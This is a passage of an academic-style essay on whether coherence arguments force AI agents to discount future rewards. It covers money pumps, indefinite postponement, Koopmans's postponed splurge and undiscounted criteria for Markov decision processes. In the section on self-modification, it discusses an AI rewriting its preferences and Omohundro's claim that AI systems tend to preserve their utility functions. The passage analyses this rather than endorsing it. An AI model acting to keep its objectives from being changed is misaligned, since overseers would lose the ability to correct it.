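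Weights can also belong to calendar dates. In Strotz's example, champagne on 26 September may matter more to someone because the date is near or because it is their birthday. Only the first kind of importance changes as the date approaches. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent whose weights may change as it ages is time-consistent if and only if it always keeps the weights of the remaining dates in the same proportions. Equal weights for all dates satisfy this condition, as do equal weights up to a fixed date and zero weight afterwards.

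This argument therefore gives the stationarity axiom only limited support. Stationarity concerns rankings made at a single moment. An agent that attaches the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on to successive calendar dates violates the axiom but never abandons a plan. Consistency requires stationarity only if the agent counts delays afresh from each new day and applies the same weights to them.

An agent whose short planning window moves forward with it violates time consistency. Suppose it gives equal weight to today and tomorrow and none to later days. On Monday it will pay to exchange 30 units on Wednesday for 16 units on Tuesday, because Wednesday lies outside its window. On Tuesday the window includes Wednesday, so the agent pays to switch back. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which a two-step planner of this kind keeps postponing a reward and never collects it.

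Even γ = 0 fails their condition, because on Monday the agent gives Tuesday a weight of zero, and no multiple of zero equals the positive weight it gives Tuesday once it arrives. This agent will not pay to switch between future rewards, but on Monday it would give up everything it will want on Tuesday for a trivial payment. Pressure towards time consistency therefore counts against myopia in the AI safety sense, except where the period the agent cares about has a fixed end, such as the end of an episode.

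Miller and Yampolskiy argue that time inconsistency isn't irrational by economists' usual definition, because the agent may have complete and transitive preferences at each moment. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's description of a person as a series of selves who may want different things. Gustafsson's money pumps don't settle this question, because they assume that preferences stay fixed throughout the series of offers. But premise 1 requires only that the agent lose, and the hyperbolic discounter loses whether we regard it as one irrational agent or as several selves in conflict.

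Financial markets give an agent a reason to discount money, but not utility. Miller and Yampolskiy show that anyone who can borrow and lend freely at 5% will treat $105 next year as equivalent to $100 now. Such an agent would be foolish to exchange $100 today for $101 next year, even if it has γ = 1, because it could lend the $100 and get back $105. Strotz warns against confusing the market rate of interest with the rate at which an agent discounts utility.

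### Why a consistent agent keeps its discount rate

A capable AI might be able to rewrite its own preferences, and it could use this ability to start or stop discounting. A hyperbolic discounter's future choices can conflict with its current preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could prevent this by freezing the weights it now gives to rewards on each future date. After m days, it would give a reward t days ahead the weight 1/(1+t+m). Switching to a constant discount factor γ would not prevent the conflict, because the new weights would differ from its current ones.

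In the earlier example, an agent that froze its weights on Monday would on Tuesday compare 16/2 with 30/3 and wait for the larger reward. The repair also makes the agent more patient over time. On the day of the repair, one day's delay halves the weight of a reward. Ten days later it reduces the weight by about 8%, and after 100 days by 1%. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an agent might not make this repair, for instance because its designers prevented it or it could bind its future self in other ways.

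An agent with a constant γ has a reason to keep it, because its future self will carry out the plan it now thinks best. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 will choose tomorrow between 10 units that day and 10.5 units a day later. Today it values these at 9 and about 8.5. If it changed to γ = 1, its future self would wait for the 10.5 units, and by its present standards it would lose about half a unit. An agent with γ = 1 that changed to γ = 0.9 would also lose half a unit by its present standards, because its future self would take the 10.

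This is an example of a broader claim by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, whom Miller and Yampolskiy cite, that AI systems would tend to preserve their utility functions. Omohundro allows exceptions where a change would affect how others behave. For example, an agent might make itself averse to yielding to blackmail so that nobody tries to blackmail it. An agent could have a similar strategic reason to become more or less patient. Without such a reason, the ability to modify itself would not lead a time-consistent agent to change its patience.

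### The axioms that exclude γ = 1

Time consistency allows γ = 1, and so does stationarity, because an undiscounted comparison of two streams stays the same when both gain an identical first period. The theorems exclude γ = 1 by other means. They require some combination of continuity over streams, a real-valued utility function, completeness and a ranking that covers every infinite stream. Sorted by whether breaking them leads to a sure loss, the main conditions compare as follows:

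| Condition | Sure loss from breaking it? | Compatible with γ = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| No preference cycles | Yes | Yes |
| Time consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Stationarity | Not by itself | Yes |
| Completeness | Disputed | Yes, but no explicit rule covers all infinite streams |
| Continuity over lotteries | No, only a near-certain one | Yes |
| Continuity over streams | No | No, if the future is endless |
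| Real-valued utility | No | No, if it must cover all infinite streams |
| Ranking of all infinite streams | Only if someone can offer them | Yes, but no explicit rule gives a complete ranking |

**Continuity.** Expected utility theory also has a continuity axiom, but it concerns probabilities. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one and prefers one to sudden death, yet refuses any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Continuity over lotteries requires that a small enough risk be acceptable. Someone who violates it in this way will pay the same fixed price to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk as a one-in-a-million risk, so an exploiter can collect the payment while giving up almost nothing. Gustafsson calls this only "almost a money-pump argument" because there is still a chance that the payment makes a difference.

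Even this weaker argument does not extend to continuity over streams, which is a different axiom. Suppose an agent with γ = 1 can give up 1 unit now in return for a small reward ε in every period forever. It accepts no matter how small ε is, because the rewards eventually add up to more than 1 unit. The agent violates continuity because the stream of rewards approaches the zero stream as ε shrinks, even by Koopmans's distance, yet the agent prefers 1 unit now to the zero stream.

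But the agent has not been cheated. With ε = 0.001, it recovers its unit after 1,000 periods and gains from then on. The exploiter here has to deliver the full stream, whereas in Gustafsson's case the exploiter almost certainly delivers nothing. The exploiter also has to deliver a single reward that arrives later and later, even though the product topology counts such a reward as close to nothing. Someone who does not discount will deny that a late reward is nearly worthless, so the argument would have to assume the impatience it was meant to establish. If delay makes payment less likely, risk gives the agent a reason to prefer earlier rewards even if it is not impatient.

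An agent with transitive, unchanging preferences does not need a real-valued utility function to avoid being exploited through trades. If it strictly prefers what it gets in each trade to what it gives up, then after any finite number of trades it strictly prefers what it holds to what it started with, so it cannot end up with its original holding minus a fee. If its preferences are also complete, it can look ahead through any finite set of offers and choose the best sure outcome available.

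Such an agent could, for instance, rank streams by their long-run average and look at the first period only to break ties. No real-valued utility function can represent this ranking, but it contains no cycle that an exploiter could use. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, likewise points to formal models of choice under risk in which agents violate continuity, and to others in which they violate both continuity and completeness.

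**Completeness.** Undiscounted comparisons can leave an agent without a preference between two streams. Let stream x pay 1 unit in the first period, nothing in the next two, 1 unit in each of the next four, nothing in the next eight, and so on. Let y pay 1 unit whenever x pays nothing. At the ends of successive blocks, x is ahead by 1, behind by 1, ahead by 3, behind by 5 and ahead by 11. These swings keep growing, as do the swings in the running average of x's lead, so average overtaking does not rank either stream above the other. Adding a unit at the start of x does not change this. The agent therefore has what philosophers call a preferential gap between x and y. If it were indifferent, the extra unit would make it prefer x.

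An exploiter can try to use this gap by offering the agent y in exchange for x plus one extra unit. The agent has no preference against the trade and may accept. The exploiter then offers x alone for y, and if the agent accepts again, it has lost the extra unit. But its preferences do not require it to accept either offer.

Gustafsson rules out this escape with a longer series of offers. The agent pays a small fee at the start because, if it refuses, choices that its preferences allow could leave it with something worse. The argument assumes that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options still open to it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you turned down earlier, which violates this assumption. An agent that gave up x plus one unit would then refuse plain x and keep y. Thornley shows that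 if the agent has transitive strict preferences and foresight, this policy protects it without ever requiring it to act against a preference.

Gustafsson objects that options turned down in the past are sunk costs and should not matter now. This may be a good objection about what rationality requires, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI, because a system that follows Thornley's policy avoids the loss whether or not the policy is rational. Bales nevertheless suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when used to model how AI systems behave.

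Even if the argument succeeds, it does not favour discounting. The agent could fill the gap in its preferences by ranking x above y, y above x, or the two as equal, and do the same for other pairs as they come up. Complete rankings without time preference exist, even if nobody can write one down. Gustafsson does not require an agent to have compared every pair in advance, because he treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them.

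**All infinite streams.** A ranking is required to cover every infinite stream, but an agent that cannot compare x with y can be exploited only if someone is able to offer it both, including the payments in the remotest periods. Bales points out that an agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation, and thinks that only finite sequences of decisions are appropriate for modelling AI. Lattimore and Hutter keep γ = 1 in their framework by allowing only environments in which the expected remaining reward shrinks towards zero. Infinite sequences of offers cause separate problems, which in Gustafsson's examples affect even agents that simply prefer more money to less.

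### Whether capable AI will satisfy even the standard axioms

Whether AI systems will respond to a threatened loss is a separate question from which axioms that threat could enforce. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence acts as an incentive, which can work in three ways. An agent may reform its own preferences, the people or processes that create agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete others.

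Grace describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. If the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted $1 a week and has a reason to change.

Grace expects such reforms to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. A creature that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on a rate in that range. Consistently valuing red balls more on Tuesdays isn't incoherent, and the creature would face no obvious internal pressure to stop. By the same reasoning, an agent whose choices imply discount factors between 0.98 and 1 would probably settle in that range, and one with a consistent γ of 1 would keep it. Grace does not claim to know how strong the force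 toward coherence is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Writing on AI risk often makes the stronger claim that theorems prove agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found none that proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that four axioms are equivalent to maximising expected utility, but it is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

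One critic replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two of a finite number of possible worlds, and no cycle of switches extracts money from it. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand money to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than requiring expected utility. The critic acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness and prices that do not change over time. A hyperbolic discounter's prices do change, so the theorem does not apply to the reversal between Tuesday and Wednesday.

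Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other routes to the same conclusion. johnswentworth's later *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a deterministic decision process in which the values concern the state at some final time. Even if this kind of theorem succeeds, it doesn't support discounting, because an agent that cares only about the final state has no preference for earlier rewards.

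Bales doubts that capable AI will avoid exploitation completely. Full coherence takes computing power and development effort that could go into other abilities, and it offers limited protection, since fraud and threats work on coherent agents too. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, two of three members may prefer X to Y, a different pair may prefer Y to Z, and the remaining pair may prefer Z to X.

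Bales thinks AIs still face pressure towards coherence, and that it is strongest in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. A choice between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday could easily be such a situation. But the axioms that exclude γ = 1 depend on choices between endless streams whose running totals never settle, which are unlikely to meet those conditions.

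## Indefinite postponement by agents that do not discount

The strongest practical argument for discounting is that an agent that does not discount (γ = 1) may find at every step that it would do better to wait, and so wait forever and get nothing. This can happen even if no one exploits the agent. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the philosopher John Pollock's 1983 illustration of the problem, a bottle of EverBetter Wine that keeps improving forever. Whichever day its owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better, so an immortal owner who always waits for the better day never drinks it.

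AI agents could have the same weakness. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that uses resources to maintain a reservoir of value and can tap all of it at any step. If the agent believes its horizon is infinite, it keeps maintaining the reservoir and never taps it. Suppose the reservoir holds n units at step n and the agent loses half a unit for each further step it waits. With γ = 1, waiting one more step always gives a net gain of half a unit, so the agent waits forever and collects nothing. With γ = 0.99, it taps the reservoir at about step 49.

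This loss involves a single finite prize, so it is less far-fetched than a trade between endless streams. If discounting were the only way to prevent it, that would give the inference to myopia an argument against γ = 1, which money pumps don't provide.

### Three growing prizes

Suppose an agent can take one prize, once, at a step of its choice. Waiting one more step is better than taking the current prize if the next prize is more than 1/γ times as large.

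In the first case, the prize is worth n at step n. It always grows, so an agent with γ = 1 always waits. But the growth factor, (n+1)/n, falls towards 1. For an agent with γ = 0.99, it reaches 1/γ at step 99, where the agent is indifferent between taking 99 units immediately and 100 units one step later.

Now suppose the prize at step n is worth 1 − 1/n. It never reaches 1 but grows at every step, so the agent with γ = 1 still waits forever. The agent with γ = 0.99 waits until step 10, when the prize is worth 0.9. Waiting one more step would be worth the same after discounting, because 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9.

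Finally, if the prize doubles at each step, waiting one step multiplies its discounted value by 2γ, so every agent with γ above 1/2 waits forever.

| Prize at step n | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Never takes it | Step 99 or 100 | Step 2 |
| 1 − 1/n | Never takes it | Step 10 or 11 | Step 2 |
| 2ⁿ | Never takes it | Never takes it | Never takes it |

The agent with γ = 0.51 has an effective horizon of about two steps, yet it never takes the doubling prize. It maximises a discounted sum, so it satisfies the axioms of the impatience theorems. Each of its options has a finite discounted value, but those values grow without limit, so none is the highest.

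Discounting therefore prevents postponement only when it reduces the reward's value faster than waiting increases it. If rewards cannot exceed some fixed limit, any γ below 1 eventually does this. Without such a limit, for every positive γ some reward grows fast enough to keep the agent waiting.

### Koopmans's postponed splurge

Economists encountered the problem in the theory of optimal growth. *On the concept of optimal economic growth* (Koopmans, 1965) asks how an economy with a growing population should divide its output between consumption and new capital over an endless future. One possible path has the highest consumption per head that the economy can maintain forever. If people on this path each give up one unit of consumption for a short time, any one later generation can enjoy one extra unit per head for an equally short time.

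Suppose the planner adds up the welfare of every person, so that larger generations count for more. The extra unit then does more good the later people consume it, because later generations are larger. Shiell (2005) explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that the benefit from saving has no limit, but the planner never obtains it because waiting longer is always better. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

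Rendall writes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* that economists often use this paradox to argue that we must discount. Potužák reports that Olson and Bailey made a similar argument in 1981. In their version, savings that earn compound interest can grow without limit, so a person without time preference should postpone all income forever, unless extra consumption eventually becomes worthless.

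Here too, a little discounting may not be enough. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans 1975) gives the example of a population that grows by 3% a year, for which an optimal path exists only if the discount rate is at least 3%. At a rate of 1%, a reward a century away keeps about 37% of its weight, but the population is then about 19 times as large, so a unit per head in a century counts for about seven times as much as a unit per head now. At exactly 3% the two effects cancel, and the planner gives equal weight to the welfare per head of every generation.

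Koopmans found that an optimal path can exist without discounting. If the planner counts welfare per head and disregards the size of each generation, an optimal path exists at a discount rate of zero, but not at negative rates. On the best sustainable path, a unit saved then yields one unit later, whatever the date, so the planner gains nothing by waiting.

Koopmans inferred from the case of a growing population that, when the future has no end, mathematics can rule out some ethical principles that seem acceptable in themselves. A participant in the discussion of the paper instead suggested giving up infinite horizons before ethical principles. Ten years later, Koopmans held that nobody should settle the question of discounting entirely in advance, because most decision makers will first want to know what an objective would make them do in given circumstances. On this view, the right discount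 rate depends on the available opportunities, but it does not follow that coherence requires impatience.

### Agents that live forever

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) studies postponement in agents that learn from rewards. In one example, a prize is worth 1 − 1/n if taken at step n. An agent that maximises its total reward over a lifetime of m steps waits until step m to take it. The delay grows with m, and in the limit the agent never takes the prize and receives zero, although it could have got arbitrarily close to 1.

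In a related example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that works for k days in a row earns k² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100, but if it lives forever, it puts off its holiday forever.

The second example can be solved without discounting. The agent could alternate between work and holiday, making each spell of work a day longer than the last. The holidays would lengthen much faster than the spells of work, so its long-run average reward would approach one unit per day, the highest possible. The agent postpones its holiday forever because it applies the best plan for a finite life to an infinite one.

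However, the long-run average doesn't distinguish between taking a single prize at step 10, at step 1,000 or never, because it is zero in every case. Hutter's main theorem compares this average with the discounted value of future rewards, rescaled so that the remaining weights add up to 1. If both quantities converge as time passes, they converge to the same number, for every bounded reward stream and any positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum. They don't always both converge. In the stream 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the average approaches 1/2, while the discounted value with a constant γ keeps alternating between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ). The theorem concerns two valuations of the same stream, so it doesn't imply that a discounter and an average maximiser would choose the same stream.

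Hutter criticises a constant discount factor γ because it fixes in advance how far ahead the agent plans. An effective horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Hutter instead recommends weights that fall roughly as the inverse square of the time step, such as 1/(k(k+1)) for step k. At step k, half of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps, so the agent becomes more farsighted as it ages.

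The weights 1/(n(n+1)) have a finite sum, but they prevent postponement less reliably than a constant discount factor γ does. If the prize at step n is n², its weighted value is n/(n+1), which increases at every step, so the agent never takes the prize. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes it at step 199.

Agents that care too little about the future can also procrastinate. Lattimore and Hutter's planner with a short moving window never collects its reward, whereas an agent with a constant γ below 1 does in the same environment. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulated a hyperbolic discounter that could keep taking a small immediate reward or leave it for a better delayed one. At each step the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then leave, so it never left.

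### Cures that leave γ at 1

The simplest way to avoid indefinite postponement is for the opportunity to stop growing. If a wine peaks after 30 years, an owner with γ = 1 drinks it after 30 years. The prize has to reach its maximum at some date. An upper limit alone is not enough, since the prize of 1 − 1/n never reaches its limit of 1. Koopmans's 1975 lecture includes a model in which people live on a fixed stock of an essential resource until it runs out. Without discounting, the best plan postpones nothing and gives everyone the same amount, at the level that yields the most utility per unit of the resource. With discounting, the best plan gives more to the people who live earlier, and the stock runs out sooner.

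Shiell removes the splurge by requiring that consumption per head never fall. No generation can then run down its capital for a splurge, so there is no longer a reason to save for one. The best remaining path rises to the highest sustainable level without any discounting, even when the planner counts every person equally. The planner still takes the endless future into account.

A deadline also prevents indefinite postponement, since an agent with γ = 1 takes a growing prize at the last permitted step. But the outcome depends heavily on the date. When Koopmans imposed a horizon of one century on the growing economy, consumption was concentrated towards the end and the capital stock fell to zero. An agent with a deadline ignores whatever comes after it, so it is in effect myopic if the deadline is close, but it will wait a million steps for a growing prize if the deadline is that far away.

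The agent could also settle for a good enough option. When the prize is 1 − 1/n, an agent that stops at 0.99 waits until step 100 and gives up at most 0.01. When the prize is n, the possible results have no upper limit, so no threshold is close to optimal, but a threshold of 1,000 still guarantees 1,000 units. Both rules make the agent wait about ten times as long as discounting with γ = 0.99 would, so neither makes it myopic.

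### Commitment and the absence of a best option

A threshold protects an agent only if the agent sticks to it. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) includes a puzzle in which God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After each day in Hell, God offers to add two more days in Heaven in exchange for another day in Hell. The man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. Discounting would prevent this. If a day in Hell is as bad as a day in Heaven is good, a man with γ = 0.99 would accept twenty offers and refuse the next.

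According to Arntzenius and colleagues, the man's mistake is simpler, in that he never considers which later offers he will accept. Yet foresight alone may not be enough. Suppose that an agent with γ = 1 is offered the prize worth n and predicts its own choices. At each step, it should take the prize if it would not take it at any later step, and otherwise wait. No pattern of choices satisfies this rule. If the agent would take the prize at step 50 and at no later step, then at step 51 it would expect never to take the prize, and so would take it. If it would not take the prize at any step, it should take it at every step.

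In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She loses her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many, and otherwise more apple is better. Adding any particular piece improves her result whatever else she takes, but she is expelled if she takes them all. Even if she chooses all her pieces at once, no acceptable choice is best, because she could always take one more piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to take each option that is better whatever else it does. Discounting cannot solve this version, because nothing in it happens later than anything else.

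If Eve chooses one piece at a time, she benefits from committing in advance to a limit, such as taking the first million pieces and no more. The commitment has to be very reliable, because if she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she will almost surely take infinitely many. An agent waiting for a growing prize can manage with a less reliable commitment, because its commitment to stop has to work only once.

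Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve should take every piece if she cannot bind herself and has no influence over her later choices. They regard her as perfectly rational and blame her ruin on her inability to commit herself. They also conclude that arguments from a sure loss across a set of bets have no force in infinite cases. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes their defence of the decision rule, arguing that their principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that disasters can count against a decision rule even if they strike only agents who cannot bind themselves.

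Even if Meacham is right, the agent's time preference need not be at fault. An agent with γ = 1 ranks the growing prizes without any cycle, placing later prizes above earlier ones and never taking a prize last. It goes wrong because it tries to choose the best option from a set that has none. In decision processes with finitely many states and actions, undiscounted criteria have optimal policies, so the agent can choose a best option.

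An AI that waits forever loses out whether or not waiting is rational, so its designers have a reason to prevent this. Discounting is a convenient way to do so because, with bounded rewards, it works without a separate threshold for each problem. But a designer could choose γ = 0.999999, and the agent would then wait about a million steps for the prize that is worth n at step n. An agent with γ = 1 that could modify itself would have a reason to bind itself to stop at step 1,000 rather than adopt γ = 0.99. Adopting γ = 0.99 would make it stop near step 100, which is worse by its own standards, and would also change its choices where waiting does no harm.

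## Ranking policies without discounting in finite decision processes

The impatience theorems are about rankings of infinite reward streams, usually of all of them. But an agent only has to choose among its policies, which in a given environment can produce just some of those streams. Setting γ = 1 makes it hard to rank every stream or to define a utility function over all of them, but the agent needs neither if it can still sensibly rank the streams its policies can produce.

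### The streams that policies produce

A finite Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the two together determine its reward and the probability of each next state. A policy is stationary if the way it selects actions depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic stationary policies.

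*An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson 2022) notes that the expected rewards of a stationary policy are the sum of a repeating pattern and a remainder that shrinks to zero exponentially fast. For instance, the stream (5, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) repeats 1, 0 forever, with 4 and 3 extra units in the first two periods. Streams with ever-longer blocks of ones and zeros, such as the pair that average overtaking could not compare, do not have this form, so no stationary policy in a finite process produces them.

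### Three ways to compare streams without discounting

Let Dₙ be the lead of stream x over stream y after n periods, meaning the total reward of x so far minus that of y. Three common criteria use this lead in different ways:

- **Long-run average reward** divides the lead by the number of periods. Stream x is at least as good as y if Dₙ/n does not stay below zero in the limit (formally, if its limit inferior is at least 0).
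- **Overtaking** applies the same test to the lead Dₙ itself.
- **Average overtaking** applies it to the average of all the leads so far, (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)/n.

Jonsson compares the criteria in a process with three states. In the starting state, action A pays 2 and leads to the second state, while action B pays c and leads to the third. After that, the process alternates between the second and third states whatever the agent does. It pays 0 on the way from the second state to the third and 2 on the way back. The two actions therefore produce these streams:

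A: (2, 0, 2, 0, …)
B: (c, 2, 0, 2, …)

A's lead is 2 − c after every odd period and −c after every even one. If c lies between 0 and 2, A is alternately ahead and behind, so overtaking ranks neither action above the other. Economists often use a weaker standard, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better. Both actions are then optimal for every such c, so the standard doesn't help the agent choose between them.

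Average overtaking does rank A and B. The average of 2 − c and −c is 1 − c, so the agent prefers A if c < 1, prefers B if c > 1, and is indifferent if c = 1. Under long-run average reward, A and B tie for every c, because both streams average 1 unit per period. An agent using that criterion could choose A even if B gave a million units at the start.

For an agent with discount factor γ, A is worth 2/(1+γ) − c more than B, so the agent prefers B when c exceeds 2/(1+γ). This threshold is about 1.333 for γ = 0.5 and 1.005 for γ = 0.99.

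| Criterion | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average reward | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Overtaking | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | B |
| Average overtaking | A | Tie | B | B |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | A | A | B | B |
| Discounting, γ = 0.5 | A | A | A | B |

As γ approaches 1, the switching point approaches 1, which is also the switching point under average overtaking. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) defines a criterion that compares two streams by the limit of their difference in discounted value as γ rises to 1. This criterion always agrees with average overtaking on the streams that stationary policies produce in finite processes.

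### The axioms behind average overtaking

Jonsson shows that, for stationary policies, a few axioms leave little alternative to average overtaking. The axioms are Pareto, anonymity, stationarity and two others. One is that adding the same stream to both streams in a comparison does not change their ranking. The other is that x is at least as good as y if, for every large enough n, x is better than y when both streams are set to zero after period n.

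Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies these five axioms, any policy that is best among the stationary ones under that ranking is also best under average overtaking. If the ranking also compares every pair of streams from stationary policies and satisfies a continuity axiom, it must agree with average overtaking on all those streams. An ordering of these streams can therefore be complete, Paretian and anonymous, and a best stationary policy always exists.

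Jonsson's continuity axiom differs from Koopmans's in that it defines the distance between two streams as the sum of their differences over all periods, capped at 1. A stream that gives a reward of ε > 0 in every period is then at the maximum distance from the zero stream, however small ε is. An agent with γ = 1 can therefore prefer this stream to a single unit of reward now without violating the axiom.

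Jonsson also derives average overtaking from the Pareto axiom, the axiom about adding streams, and the compensation principle introduced by Jonsson and Voorneveld. Under this principle, if a stream has a long-run average, that average is fair compensation for delaying the whole stream by one period. In the three-state process, B delays A's stream by one period and yields c in the meantime. A's stream averages 1, so c = 1 is fair compensation.

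The principle can be justified without appealing to averages. Suppose that receiving c exactly compensates the agent for a one-period delay of the stream (a, b, a, b, …). By stationarity, a second c compensates it for a second period of delay, so (c, c, a, b, …) is as good as (a, b, a, b, …). These streams differ only in their first two periods. Given Pareto, anonymity and the axiom about adding streams, the agent must compare such streams by their totals, so 2c = a + b and c is the average of a and b.

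Average overtaking follows quickly from the compensation principle. Suppose the stream of leads D = (D₁, D₂, D₃, …) is bounded and has a long-run average. The difference between x and y in any period is the change in the lead, so x − y equals D minus the same stream delayed by one period. Comparing x with y therefore amounts to comparing D with (0, D). Fair compensation for the delay would be the average lead, and (0, D) gives zero instead, so D is better than (0, D) exactly when the average lead is positive.

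Koopmans's postulates imply that an agent prefers an endless alternation of good and bad periods to start with a good one. Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion also ranks that order higher because, by the principle, an agent that delays (1, 0, 1, 0, …) by one period without compensation loses the stream's average reward, half a unit. Yet swapping the rewards of any two periods makes no difference under their criterion, so a preference for starting with the good period is not enough to show that an agent discounts.

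### Why this does not contradict Basu and Mitra

Basu and Mitra proved that no function that assigns a number to every infinite stream can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity. Average overtaking satisfies both axioms on all bounded streams, but it doesn't compare every pair of them. It compares all the streams that stationary policies produce. A fixed finite process has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so we can number them by rank, giving the worst policy 1, the next worst 2, and so on.

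If policies can randomise, representing the ranking with a utility function may again be impossible. Suppose the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 in its starting state, then moves to a second state where it faces the same choice at every step forever. If it picks 1 with probability q at the start and probability p at each later step, its expected rewards are (q, p, p, p, …). Average overtaking ranks these streams by p and uses q only to break ties. A utility function would therefore need a separate interval of values for every p, which is impossible for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's proof.

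The ranking is still complete, and its best policy is the obvious one, p = q = 1. An agent can find the best option, or at least a good one, without assigning a number to every option it rejects.

### One policy for every γ close to 1

In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell connected these undiscounted criteria with ordinary discounting by proving that, in any finite decision process, some stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. In his abstract, reproduced on the website Celebratio, Blackwell describes his method as treating γ = 1 "as a limiting case" of γ < 1.

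Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give a short version of the proof. The discounted value of a stationary policy solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either always zero or crosses zero only finitely many times between γ = 0 and γ = 1. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and starting states, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1, after which the ranking of policies never changes.

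A Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal by average overtaking, but the converse can fail. In the three-state process with c = 1, average overtaking is indifferent between A and B, whereas every agent with γ below 1 prefers A. To see how the criteria are related, write the discounted value of a stationary policy for a small discount rate r as

g/r + h + kr + …

where g is the long-run average reward and h reflects what the policy gains or loses before it settles into that average. Long-run average reward compares policies only by g. Average overtaking compares them by g and then, if they tie, by h. Blackwell optimality continues through all the remaining terms. The discounter's impatience still matters in the limit, but only when two policies are equal in both their long-run average and what they gain on the way to it.

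How close γ must be to 1 depends on the process. With c = 1.1 in Jonsson's example, an agent chooses B, as an undiscounted agent would, if γ is above about 0.82. With c = 1.01, γ must exceed about 0.980, and with c = 1.001, about 0.998. Since c can be as close to 1 as we like, no single γ below 1 makes an agent choose as an undiscounted agent would in every finite process.

For larger processes, the threshold can be extremely low. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, derive bounds from the number of states n, the largest reward W (all rewards being integers) and the common denominator M of the transition probabilities. They construct processes in which the discount rate per step must be below 1/((2W−1)Mⁿ⁻¹). With 10 states, rewards no larger than 1 and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, that is one in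 a billion. Their examples contain a chain of states in which each transition has only probability 1/M, so an agent may have to give weight to very unlikely or distant events to identify the best policy. They also prove that a rate below about one in 1.8 trillion is small enough for any process of that size.

For a finite collection of processes, the largest of their thresholds works for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact in a framework for training models to reason, where each problem is a decision process that ends after finitely many steps. If γ is between the largest threshold and 1, policies that are optimal with discounting are also optimal without it.

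Blackwell's theorem weakens the link between axioms and behaviour. Two agents can follow the same policy even if γ equals 1 for only one of them, so that only one satisfies the axioms for constant discounting.

### Policies that are nearly optimal for many agents

An agent or its designer may not know the right discount factor precisely enough to make an exact optimum worth finding. In *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, Neyman (2023) instead looks for policies that stay nearly optimal when the valuation of payoff streams changes slightly.

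Neyman considers additive valuations, scaled so that a constant stream of 1 is worth 1. They must value one stream at least as much as another whenever its running total never falls behind the other's. Neyman proves that every such valuation is a mixture of an impatient valuation and a patient one. An impatient valuation is a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that never increase over time. A patient valuation depends only on the long run and lies between the eventual lows and highs of the running average. Chichilnisky's criterion, once rescaled, is such a mixture if its long-run part meets the same condition on running totals.

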